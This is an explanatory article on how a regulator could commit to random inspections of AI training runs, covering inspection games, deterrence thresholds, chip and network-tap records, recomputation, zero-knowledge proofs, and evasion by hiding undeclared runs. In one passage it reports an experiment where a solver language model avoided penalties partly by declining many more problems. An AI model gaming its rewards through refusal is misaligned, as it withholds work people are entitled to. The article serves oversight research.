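# Committing to random inspections of AI training runs: what an announced audit rule tells a developer

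## What is the problem, and who are the players?

An audit rule is a procedure that an authority announces in advance and then uses to decide which cases to inspect, when and how. Tax offices and tram companies work this way because they cannot check every return or every ticket. A regulator of artificial intelligence (AI) could likewise announce that it will inspect one in eight training runs of large AI models, pick the runs by lot, and inspect them. Whether a developer obeys depends on how it interprets the announcement. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work that out.

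A training run is the computation that uses data to set an AI model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. It often lasts weeks or months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, finds that training times for the leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that the longest run that makes economic sense is about nine months, because beyond that a developer would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms.

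One player is a developer that plans several such runs and faces a rule that is burdensome to obey. The rule might require the developer to declare all its training data, which could invite lawsuits or reveal ideas to rivals. Or it might cap the compute (the amount of calculation) used in any one run, which could mean a weaker model. The other player is a regulator with a small staff. Here, an inspection means examining one training run, or its records, for a breach of the rule. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists compute use and the origin of training data among the things that outsiders can check now or could check soon.

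One reason not to inspect every training run is that there are too few people to do it. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for makers of general-purpose models, had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The uncertainty is large, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 models for 2030. The count leaves out models that have not been made public and treats a base model and its later refinements as one.

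Thirty models is not an impossible number to oversee. Chloé Touzet of the organisation SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and a regulator might be able to inspect every training run for those models. For less capable models, or in a few years' time, it will have to choose which runs to inspect.

The better reason for sampling is that inspections can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival states that agree to pause AI development and pay for monitoring. With the paper's illustrative payoffs, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make cheating no better than compliance. But a state that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of not being caught in time. Sampling therefore suits rules that someone would break only after weighing the risk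 against the gain, and is a poor choice when even one breach is unacceptable.

Repeated audits are more likely than a single audit to catch a breach that stays in place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a fault in a checked control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a given fault is then 32% in one audit and 68.6% over three annual audits. Sampling can also work within a single run. In *SciCheck* (2026), a verifier recomputes ten randomly drawn segments, and by the paper's bound, a run with 30% of its segments fabricated should pass at most 3% of the time.

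### An invented example, and the terms it needs

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer gets 0 if it complies, gains 20 if it commits a violation that goes undetected, and loses 180 if the violation is detected. The regulator loses 2 for each inspection. If there is a violation, an inspection finds it with probability 0.8, the detection probability, *d*. An undetected violation does harm of 100. The table gives the average result for each side.

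| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | Regulator −2, developer 0 | Regulator −22, developer −140 |
| Regulator does not inspect | Regulator 0, developer 0 | Regulator −100, developer 20 |

The −140 combines a 0.8 chance of losing 180 with a 0.2 chance of gaining 20. The −22 is the cost of the inspection plus a 0.2 chance that the harm of 100 happens anyway.

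A player's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Suppose the regulator inspects each run with probability *q*, the inspection rate. Violating is then worth 20 − 160*q* to the developer on average, and complying is worth 0. At an inspection rate of 5%, violating is worth 12, so the developer's best response is to violate. At 20%, violating is worth −12, so the developer complies. The two choices are worth the same at 12.5%. This is the deterrence threshold, the lowest inspection rate at which the developer complies (a tie counts as compliance). At that rate a violator has only a 10% chance of being detected, but the penalty is large enough to deter the developer anyway.

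A *mixed strategy* is a choice that a player leaves to chance, with fixed probabilities. For example, the regulator could roll an eight-sided die for each run and inspect whenever it shows a one. The table shows why the regulator might randomise. If the developer is sure to comply, the regulator saves money by not inspecting. But if the regulator doesn't inspect, the developer violates, so the regulator wants to inspect, and then the developer complies again. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that the same cycle leads both sides to randomise in a family of such games.

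A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. In the example's equilibrium, the regulator inspects 12.5% of runs and the developer violates on 2.5% of them. The 12.5% inspection rate makes the developer indifferent between violating and complying. The 2.5% violation rate makes the regulator indifferent between inspecting a run and skipping it, because an inspection prevents harm of 80 × 0.025 = 2 on average, which equals its cost.

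Doubling the developer's loss on detection to 360 lowers the equilibrium inspection rate to about 6.6% but leaves the violation rate at 2.5%, because only the regulator's costs and benefits determine how often the developer violates. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this result under its usual name, the "paradox of penalties".

All of that assumes that each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor and an AI operator in this way, for rules on deleting personal data from trained models. In a *leader-follower game*, one side commits to a strategy, and the other sees the commitment before responding. For example, the regulator announces that it will inspect one run in eight, and the developer plans its runs knowing that rate. Economists also call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who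 in 1934 described a market in which one firm moves first. Committing first can help the inspector. When von Stengel lets the inspector commit to the same random schedule it would have used anyway, the other side stops choosing at random whether to obey, and obeys as long as inspections remain.

The demanding part is *commitment*, which means binding oneself in advance to follow a rule even when one would later prefer not to. To commit to a random audit rule, the regulator must fix the probabilities beforehand, select runs at random, and inspect every run selected. If the rule works and every developer complies, each inspection costs 2 and finds nothing. A committed regulator still carries out the inspection, even though it would cancel if it considered only the case at hand.

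The remaining terms concern belief. A *prior belief* is the probability that someone gives to a claim before seeing new evidence, and a *posterior belief* is the probability afterwards. Say the regulator thinks that 10% of runs break the rule, then inspects one run and finds nothing. Of 1,000 such runs, 100 would be in breach, and inspectors would catch 80 of them and miss 20. The 900 honest runs would all pass, since inspectors in the example never raise a false alarm. So 920 runs pass, and 20 of those are in breach. The regulator's belief that this run breaks the rule should fall from 10% to 20/920, or about 2.2%. *Bayes' rule* is the general form of the sum. Multiply the prior by the chance of the evidence if the claim is true, and divide by the overall chance of the evidence:

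(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.022

A developer can reason about the regulator in the same way, with each visit that comes or fails to come as its evidence.

### What a developer may be unsure of

"Uncertainty about inspections" can mean several different things, and they do not act on the developer in the same way.

The developer may not know the inspection rate, in which case it acts on its own estimate. If the true rate is 20% but the developer believes it is 5%, it breaks the rules, and the regulator pays for inspections that don't deter it.

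A developer may know the inspection rate without knowing whether a particular run has been selected. Sampling works because of this uncertainty. If the developer learns that inspectors will visit a run, violating the rule on that run is worth −140. If it learns that they will not, violating is worth 20, and the developer breaks the rule there without risk.

It may also be unclear what the inspectors look for. The deterrence threshold in the example is 0.1/*d*, where *d* is the chance that an inspection finds the violation. For a violation that inspectors find only 40% of the time, the threshold doubles to 25%. If they read only the records of chip use, a developer can leave data undeclared without being caught, however often they inspect. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, raise a similar worry about audits of the human feedback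 that developers use to train models. People who supply the feedback can partly learn which samples auditors tend to recheck, and even a little of this knowledge helps someone who wants to slip bad data through.

Finally, the developer may doubt that the regulator will do as it says. Suppose the regulator announces an inspection rate of 15%, well above the threshold. The developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the regulator means it and a 40% chance that no inspector will ever come. The developer therefore expects a rate of 0.6 × 15% = 9%, which is below the threshold, so it violates.

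The regulator can disclose or withhold each of the inspection rate, the result of the draw and the inspectors' checklist. It can also fix in advance a rule, called a message policy, for what it will tell developers about its planned inspections. But publishing a promise to inspect doesn't prove that the regulator will do so, because a regulator that didn't intend to inspect could publish the same promise. The developer has to decide on other grounds whether to believe it.

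### From test bans to information design

Inspection games grew out of arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events should choose them. The examples were goods from an assembly line under a limit on military production, and seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, then let the inspector announce a mixed strategy in advance. The other side cannot do the same, because it has already promised to comply and can hardly announce that it will cheat. A developer with a legal duty is in much the same position. Between 1965 and 1968, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns also worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on games whose players do not fully know the game and must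 learn from what others do. By the time Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) surveyed the field in *Inspection games*, the applications included accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance, and the inspector who leads by announcing a strategy had become a standard part of the theory. Security agencies also adopted leader-follower models, and Kim and colleagues list the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport among the users.

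Information design came later, from economics. It studies what a party that can commit to a disclosure policy should reveal to influence another's choice. Its best-known model is Bayesian persuasion, which *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) traces to Kamenica and Gentzkow in 2011, with a close forerunner by Rayo and Segal in 2010. A regulator with an audit rule may have to commit both to what it will do, like the leader in an inspection game, and to what it will say, like the sender in Bayesian persuasion.

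A search in late 2026 found no paper that treats random inspection of AI training runs as a problem of information design, though there is closely related work. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) solves for the best audit probabilities when an agency commits to them in advance and can check only a fraction of cases, but its main example is people who apply for social benefits. Kim and colleagues propose leader-follower games for several kinds of AI oversight, and say that estimating the payoffs these games need is an unsolved problem. Gan fully solves a model with costly monitoring, but its players are states and its payoffs are assumed.

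Work on verification instead examines what outsiders could establish about a run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) surveys the options and warns that researchers have yet to examine many implementation questions in detail. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and 47 co-authors set out four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should withstand deception. Neither the games nor the verification schemes have been tested in a real programme of random inspections of training runs. Much of what follows therefore applies general results to this case, and those results are reliable only to the extent that their assumptions match an actual regulator and developer.

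## What can an inspector check, and how much checking is enough?

In the invented example, an inspection finds a violation with probability 0.8. An inspector could not get near that figure by walking around a data centre, because a run that breaks a data rule runs on the same chips in the same building as one that obeys it, and differs only in what the chips compute. So an inspection depends on the records a run leaves and on how many of them the inspector checks.

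### How a run leaves records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips keep the first of these records. At random moments during a run, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip, copies the part of the model's parameters that the chip holds in memory, and stores a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. A developer can hand over the hash without revealing the file, and is then committed to that file because it has no practical way to find a different one with the same hash.

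The developer keeps a training transcript containing the run's settings, its data in the order used, and checkpoints (full copies of the parameters saved during training). Later, an inspector picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that explains it. The inspector then reruns a few randomly chosen stretches of training, from one checkpoint to the next, and checks whether each result is close to the saved one. A transcript that passes these checks shows how much compute the run used and what data went in.

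Shavit also worked out how many chips to inspect. If a developer has 100,000 chips, a regulator that wants a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end needs about 3,000 chip inspections a year for a run the size of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. A run four times as large needs about 770, because it occupies more chips and an inspection is more likely to reach one of them. Watching ten million chips worldwide for runs of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The plan's weak point was that many of the chips already sold by 2023 lacked the security features it needs.

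Newer designs move the recording outside the chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one that uses network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. A tap sits where a group of servers connects to the outside, hashes everything that passes, and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the developer keeps the traffic itself. At any later time the verifier can pick some of the hashes at random, and the developer must bring the matching data into a sealed computing room inside its own data centre. Machines that each side trusts recompute the work there and release little more than a pass or a fail. The design is for rival states that expect to spy on each other. A national regulator with a legal right to see records could probably manage with fewer safeguards.

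Taps work better for inference (a trained model answering requests) than for training. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data, so the taps must either surround the whole cluster or sample very fast internal links. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that taps around a site could handle more than 100,000 chips with hardware already on the market. This works only if data cannot leave the site any other way, which guards and physical checks would have to ensure.

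Other designs sample segments of the training run. In *SciCheck*, the developer hashes its checkpoints after each pass through the data and hands over the hashes. The segments to check are then drawn using a number that did not exist at the handover, such as the next entry in a public ledger. The developer keeps the drawn segments and may delete the rest, which saves much storage. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee replays random intervals, and the company that did the training is paid only if they all pass.

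In all of these schemes, the developer commits to its records before the random draw, because a developer that already knew the draw would need honest records only for the items selected. Lim and Yong (2026) add in *Seal, Then Sample* that each job should have exactly one accepted set of hashes, filed before anyone can know the draw. Proving that the draw was fair is a separate problem, and none of these schemes works once the records are gone.

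A successful recomputation shows that a record is true, but the inspector must still check whether the recorded training was allowed. For a cap on compute, the inspector adds up the compute used in the steps. For a rule on declaring data, the inspector compares the data in the sampled steps with the declared list. Rules about meaning, such as a ban on a certain kind of content, require judgement. Cankaya would leave much of that judgement to AI inspectors, but it is not yet known how well they would resist manipulation.

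According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a rerun of the declared work should establish both that the work gives the claimed result and that nobody could practically have produced the same record another way. For training, the second point is open to doubt because the evidence for it consists of rules of thumb and a few experiments.

### How many records to draw

Suppose that a share *v* of a run's records is illicit and that the inspector checks *m* of them, drawn at random. A single draw misses the illicit records with probability 1 − *v*. All *m* draws miss them with probability (1 − *v*)<sup>*m*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

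1 − (1 − *v*)<sup>*m*</sup>

If one record in a thousand is illicit, a random sample of *m* records misses every illicit one with probability 0.999<sup>*m*</sup>. For an 80% chance of detection, that probability must be 0.2, so *m* = ln 0.2 / ln 0.999, or about 1,610 records. A 95% chance requires about 3,000.

| Records checked | 1% illicit | 0.1% illicit | 0.01% illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
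| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,610 | over 99.9% | 80% | 15% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

The required sample size does not depend on the total number of records, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. A sample of 3,000 is as informative about a billion records as about a million, so inspectors can check a smaller share of the records as runs grow. The formula holds only if a check always recognises an illicit record. If inspectors recognise only half of them, they need about twice as many draws.

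The number of checks an inspector needs depends on how much of the run a breach affects. A developer that trains on twice the data it declared will be using undeclared data in half of its steps. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang calculated in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that seven random checks would catch this with 99% probability. If the developer uses only 10% more data than it declared, the number rises to 49. Lim and Yong split one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model into 161 parts and checked three at random. If only one part were bad, this check would have a 1.9% chance of including it, and it would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to raise the chance of finding it to 95%. Random sampling is therefore a good way to enforce a compute cap or a rule on declaring data, where a breach worth committing tends to affect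 many steps, but it is unlikely to find a single forbidden document.

The 1,610 records all belong to a single inspection, so drawing them is a separate step from drawing the runs to inspect. The chance that a run is inspected is the inspection rate, *q*. The draw of records within an inspected run largely determines the detection probability, *d*. A violator is caught only if its run is inspected and the inspection detects the violation. If the regulator inspects 12.5% of runs, a violator's chance of being caught cannot exceed 12.5%, however many records the inspector checks in each run.

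The regulator can inspect fewer runs if it checks more records in each. If 0.1% of records are illicit and inspectors check 3,000 of them, *d* is 95% and the deterrence threshold falls to about 10.5% of runs. If they check 300, *d* is 26% and the threshold rises to 39%. With about 106 records per inspection, the regulator would have to inspect every run. That last plan requires checking the fewest records overall, an average of 106 per run, compared with 201 for the plan with 1,610 records per inspection and 316 for the plan with 3,000. But sending a team costs much the same however many records it checks, which is a reason to make fewer, deeper inspections. If taps and software did most of the checking, a regulator might do better to check a small sample of records from every run.

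### What recomputation and proofs cost

Recomputing a record takes roughly as much computation as making it did. If a run leaves a million records that each took the same amount of computation, checking 3,000 of them takes about 0.3% of the computation used in the run. Getting the same answer twice is the greater difficulty. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and software. Even a faithful rerun can therefore differ in the last digits.

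Reproducing results exactly looks largely solved for inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that fixing the chip type, the software versions, the way the work was split across chips and the number of requests processed together gave results identical to the last bit, except where a few routines added numbers in an unpredictable order. A program running on ordinary processors could also predict the exact output of four types of Nvidia chip.

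Training is harder to repeat exactly. When Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues made the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips exactly repeatable, it slowed by 1.6% to 8.2%. Larger models need additional ways of splitting the work, and one common method cannot yet be made exactly repeatable without greatly slowing communication. *OVIG* instead lets a replay differ from the record within a measured boundary, which avoids the slowdown but makes the inspector's test less exact.

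A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a computation gave a certain result. It reveals nothing else about the inputs, so no one has to see the records, but producing it takes a great deal of extra computing. Cankaya starts from a measured figure for zkLLM, a system that needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day and sets aside 100 chips for proofs could prove about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. A day without a failed proof would still show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computing.

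Lim and Yong timed a related method on a 70-billion-parameter model. Proving five of its 163 parts took 1,259 seconds, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. Their proofs may leak some information about the model. The proofs also cover a version converted to simpler arithmetic, so they don't show that a company's ordinary version ran as claimed.

These figures are all for inference, and the published estimates for training differ enormously. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Their own estimate for a $100 million run is an overhead of 2% to 10%, which includes about 0.33% of the budget for the proofs.

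Much of the difference arises because their design proves only selected pieces of the run and checks only 4,605 randomly drawn entries in each large matrix multiplication. This sampling of entries shrinks the proof by a factor of about 82,000. By the formula above, if 1% of the entries are wrong, that many draws miss them all with a probability of about 10<sup>−20</sup>. Even so, proving one complete training step of a 405-billion-parameter model would occupy 1,024 chips for seven hours and cost about $14,000. The budget allows for ten such proofs and some 10,600 smaller ones.

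The low estimate deserves caution because, although the slowdown from exact repetition was measured, most of the rest of the estimate was calculated. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust the parameters, for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. Their design also leaves out reinforcement learning and models that send each input to only some of their parts, both of which are increasingly important for the strongest systems. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. Recomputation is the nearer option for a regulator that wants to start soon, and Cankaya also chooses it, with proofs as the fallback.

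### Who is deterred, and what a mismatch means

Sampling deters only a party that weighs its chance of being caught. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell called such a party a *covert adversary*, which will cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. As Cankaya summarises their idea, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught times the resulting loss exceeds the expected gain. The developer in the example makes this calculation.

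Several imperfect checks are worth having together because a covert attacker loses the first time an inspector detects the deception, whereas an openly hostile one can try again after each failure. But the risk of detection will not deter every developer. A company near bankruptcy may not fear a fine, and one that expects to finish and release its model before anyone can act may not mind being found out afterwards.

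A developer that doesn't want the selected records inspected might fail to produce them. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do, and in Cankaya's design a missing record fails the check outright. Some rule of this kind is essential, because otherwise a developer with something to hide would be better off losing a record than letting an inspector see it.

Real inspectors will raise some false alarms because chips sometimes make silent errors, which the example has ignored so far. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at one per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which means 100 to 1,000 errors in a very large run. If that run has 100,000 steps and each error spoils a different one, between 0.1% and 1% of the steps in an honest run will fail to match. That is at least as many as the illicit records the inspector hopes to find. Smaller records reduce the problem,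 because dividing each step into the model's 126 layers gives 12.6 million records, and the same errors spoil at most 0.008% of them. A breach that affects whole steps still affects the same share.

Suppose that faults spoil 0.01% of records, that a breach makes 0.1% illicit, and that inspectors check 1,610 records from each run. An honest run has a 15% chance of showing at least one mismatch, and a run in breach has an 83% chance. If 10% of runs break the rule, inspectors can expect to flag about 83 runs in breach and 134 honest ones out of every 1,000 they inspect, so a developer is still more likely innocent than guilty if a mismatch is the only evidence.

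Deterrence also depends on how the regulator treats mismatches. If it punishes every one, an honest developer loses about 27 on average per inspection, which makes obeying the rule less attractive and raises the deterrence threshold from 12.5% to about 14.4%. If it is lenient, and violators can blame malfunctions for half of the mismatches that would have exposed them, the detection probability halves and the threshold doubles to 25%. With these numbers, leniency weakens deterrence more, but punishing every mismatch penalises many innocent developers. Cankaya warns that a treaty whose members treated every bug as a violation would soon collapse.

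Requiring more than one mismatch before raising the alarm helps. If inspectors check 3,000 records and require at least two mismatches, they catch about 84% of runs in breach and flag fewer than 4% of compliant ones. These figures assume that faults occur independently, but real faults may cluster on a bad memory chip or an overheated server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling faults from deliberate changes as an unsolved problem, and say that solving it will require measurements of how current chips fail.

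Exact replay also prevents a developer that has logged its software and hardware settings from blaming a mismatch on rounding. For the remaining cases, Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a procedure for gradually revealing more evidence until it is clear whether the cause was error or malice. The design of that procedure is still an open question.

### Runs that nobody declared

Inspectors select runs from a declared list, so a run missing from that list has no chance of being selected, whatever inspection rate the regulator has announced. This is the main gap in any scheme that samples declared runs, because violators may try to hide entire runs, and inspectors can't tell whether they have done so even if every declared run complies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats the search for undeclared computing as a separate goal, and divides it into finding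 unexplained work at known data centres and finding unknown data centres.

At known sites, the regulator can sample from something harder for a developer to leave off a list than training runs. Shavit's inspectors sample chips, so an undeclared run on a registered chip would still leave snapshots. Cankaya's taps record traffic from both declared and undeclared work.

An inspector can also check electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can pick out the regular rhythm of training among work declared as inference, in most cases within a day. The most successful attempt at concealment escaped notice for a day in about one run in seven, and needed 93% more compute to get the same result. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a meter cannot confirm that the declared work took place. Recomputation can help confirm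 this, so a regulator would want to use it alongside metering, which shows how much computing capacity is left for anything else.

Neither helps with a data centre that the regulator has never heard of. Shavit proposes a register of who owns each advanced chip, starting at the factories. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make such chips in 2023. Inspectors would test the register by asking owners to produce chips picked at random. The register would miss chips sold before it began, unless their owners came forward. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start soonest, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A national regulator has an easier task than a treaty body, because a company's staff,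 chip suppliers and power company are mostly subject to the same law, unless the company trains a model abroad.

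## What does a regulator gain by committing to a random rule?

A regulator must decide how many of the runs on its list to inspect and whether to commit to that number in advance. Committing can matter far more than the number. In the invented example, a regulator that commits to inspecting one run in eight loses a tenth as much as one that inspects at the same rate without committing.

### One game, two solutions

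Let *g* be the developer's gain from an undetected violation and *f* its loss from a detected one. At an inspection rate *q* and a detection probability *d*, the chance of being caught is *qd*, and violating is worth on average

(1 − *qd*)*g* − *qdf* = *g* − *qd*(*g* + *f*)

Complying is worth 0. The two are equal at the deterrence threshold:

*q*\* = *g* / (*d*(*g* + *f*))

In the example this is 20 / (0.8 × 200), or 12.5%. The gain *g* appears in the bracket because a developer caught by inspectors forgoes the gain and also suffers the loss.

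*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a similar condition, in which a firm complies if doing so costs less than the chance of detection times the sum of the fine and its other losses. It concludes that improving detection is a better way to get compliance than raising the fine. The formula only slightly supports that conclusion. Doubling *d* exactly halves the threshold, while doubling *f* from 180 to 360 lowers it nearly as much, from 12.5% to 6.6%. A stronger reason to improve detection is that better detection can still deter a developer that could not pay a larger fine.

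If the regulator does not commit, in equilibrium it inspects 12.5% of runs and the developer violates on 2.5% of all runs. The regulator loses 2.5 per run on average, of which 0.25 is the cost of inspections and 2.25 is harm from undetected violations.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a method for solving the game with commitment. For each response the follower might make, the leader finds its own best strategy among those that make that response the follower's best, then picks the best of these strategies. Here the regulator leads and the developer follows, with two possible responses. Violating is the developer's best response if the inspection rate is at most 12.5%, and the least the regulator can lose in that case is 90.25 per run. Complying is its best response if the rate is at least 12.5%, and the least the regulator can then lose is 0.25. The regulator therefore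 commits to 12.5%, or in practice slightly more. The method is also fast for games with many options, so a regulator with dozens of types of run and inspection could use it.

| What the regulator does | Share of runs in violation | Inspection cost per run | Harm per run | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects 12.5%, no commitment | 2.5% | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Commits to no inspections | 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
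| Commits to 12% | 100% | 0.24 | 90.40 | 90.64 |
| Commits to just over 12.5% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Commits to 25% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Commits to inspecting every run | 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The best commitment barely changes how often the regulator inspects, but it does change how the developer responds. Without a commitment, the regulator has a reason to inspect only if violations occur on 2.5% of runs. Violations can fall to zero under a commitment because the regulator no longer needs that reason to inspect.

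The regulator loses far more by setting the inspection rate below the threshold than by setting it above. At 12%, the developer violates on every run. At 25%, the regulator spends twice as much on inspections as it needs to, which adds only 0.25 per run. A regulator that is unsure of the threshold should therefore choose a higher rate, at least when inspections cost as little relative to the harm they prevent as they do here.

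The words "just over" matter if the developer might violate when it is indifferent between violating and complying. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* makes a similarly pessimistic assumption, that once a benefits agency has announced its audit probabilities, the claimants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the agency. The paper proves that in some cases no policy is exactly optimal. The example here is such a case, because a hostile developer violates at exactly 12.5% and complies at any higher rate, so the regulator can always lower a rate that works slightly and save money without losing compliance. The problem has no practical importance, since a rate of 13% works and costs 0.26 per run.

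Committing to a probability of inspection also differs from choosing at random whether to inspect a run and then committing to that choice. If the regulator made the random choice before each run and published the result, the developer would comply on the runs due for inspection and violate on the rest, and the regulator would lose 87.75 per run.

### Why a heavier penalty helps only a committed regulator

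In the penalty paradox, doubling the developer's loss on detection to 360 lowers an uncommitted regulator's inspection rate to about 6.6% and leaves violations at 2.5% of runs. The regulator spends 0.12 less per run on inspections but suffers 0.12 more harm because it catches fewer violations, so its total loss stays at 2.5.

An uncommitted regulator could reduce violations only by changing its own costs or benefits. For example, if an inspection cost 1 instead of 2, the violation rate would halve to 1.25%.

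A committed regulator keeps the whole benefit of the heavier penalty. It lowers its announced rate to just over 6.6%, the developer still complies, and the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.13. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* proves more generally that once its benefits agency commits, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can never make the agency worse off, even in the worst equilibrium. The proof assumes that an audit always exposes a false claim and that the penalty at least cancels what the claimant stood to gain.

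Taken literally, this argument favors enormous penalties and very few inspections. With a loss of 18,000, inspecting one run in 700 would deter the developer. But the argument leaves out the harm done when audits accuse honest people. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) includes that harm in a model of a firm, such as a lender, that announces how often it will check applicants' claims and how it will penalize those it catches lying. Applicants respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, so many combinations deter equally well. If false accusations cost the firm nothing, it does best to catch few liars and punish them harshly. A planner who takes that harm into account would catch more of them and punish each one less. Inspections of training runs will raise false alarms too, so a regulator that cares about innocent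 developers has reason to choose moderate penalties and more inspections.

The penalty paradox also appears when both players are AI models. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, one language model, the solver, writes code or declines to, and a second, the auditor, may try to write a test that the code fails. In equilibrium, punishing the solver more only reduces the auditing. The paper's remedy is to keep adjusting both models' rewards during training. This reduced the share of problems on which the solver submitted wrong code from 62% to 29%, while the share stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. However, each method had only one training run, and on a separate set of problems the solver avoided errors partly by declining much more often. The experiment suggests that a regulator could reward inspectors in a way that keeps them inspecting after violations become rare, instead of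 relying on a promise alone.

### When the option to commit cannot hurt

The gain from commitment in the example illustrates a general theorem. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in a two-player game, a leader that can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as it would in the equilibria of the game in which both players choose at the same time. Their earlier paper, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), showed that the leader has a single equilibrium payoff in all but special cases.

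The proof uses the fact that a leader can always commit to the mixed strategy it would have used in equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response to it. If the follower is indifferent between several responses, the leader can usually adjust its probabilities slightly so that the follower prefers the one that suits the leader, for example by raising the inspection rate from 12.5% to 12.6%.

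The theorem assumes that there are two players, that the leader knows the follower's payoffs, and that the follower chooses its best response. Conitzer adds that the commitment must be absolute, not merely a stated intention, and that the follower must see it before acting. The follower may see only part of the rule, but Kim and colleagues still recommend designing audits as if the other side knew the rule, since a policy that works against someone who knows it should also work against someone who knows less.

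The regulator gains from commitment in the example because its interests and the developer's are only partly opposed. Both prefer compliance with few inspections to a violation that inspectors catch. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the regulator would get the same payoff with or without commitment, because the best mixed strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy.

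The theorem also concerns only the leader's payoff, which may differ from the public's. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, the auditor of an AI operator values both thorough deletion of personal data and its own surplus, which is fines minus audit costs. The auditor always does better by announcing how intensively it will audit. But if it values the surplus enough, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the operator deletes less thoroughly. The auditor then saves on tests and collects more in fines. A regulator that keeps its fines could use commitment in the same way, so a legislature that wants compliance should be careful about funding a regulator from fines.

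A fixed rule can also be wasteful. *Commitment versus Flexibility*, a paper on enforcement, gives the example of an environmental agency that promises to investigate every spill of a certain type, however small. The promise deters polluters but leads to too many investigations. The agency would waste less if it could match its effort to the severity of each spill. A regulator of training runs can get part of this benefit without giving up commitment by announcing different inspection rates for different types of run, provided it defines the types beforehand.

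### When inspections can run out

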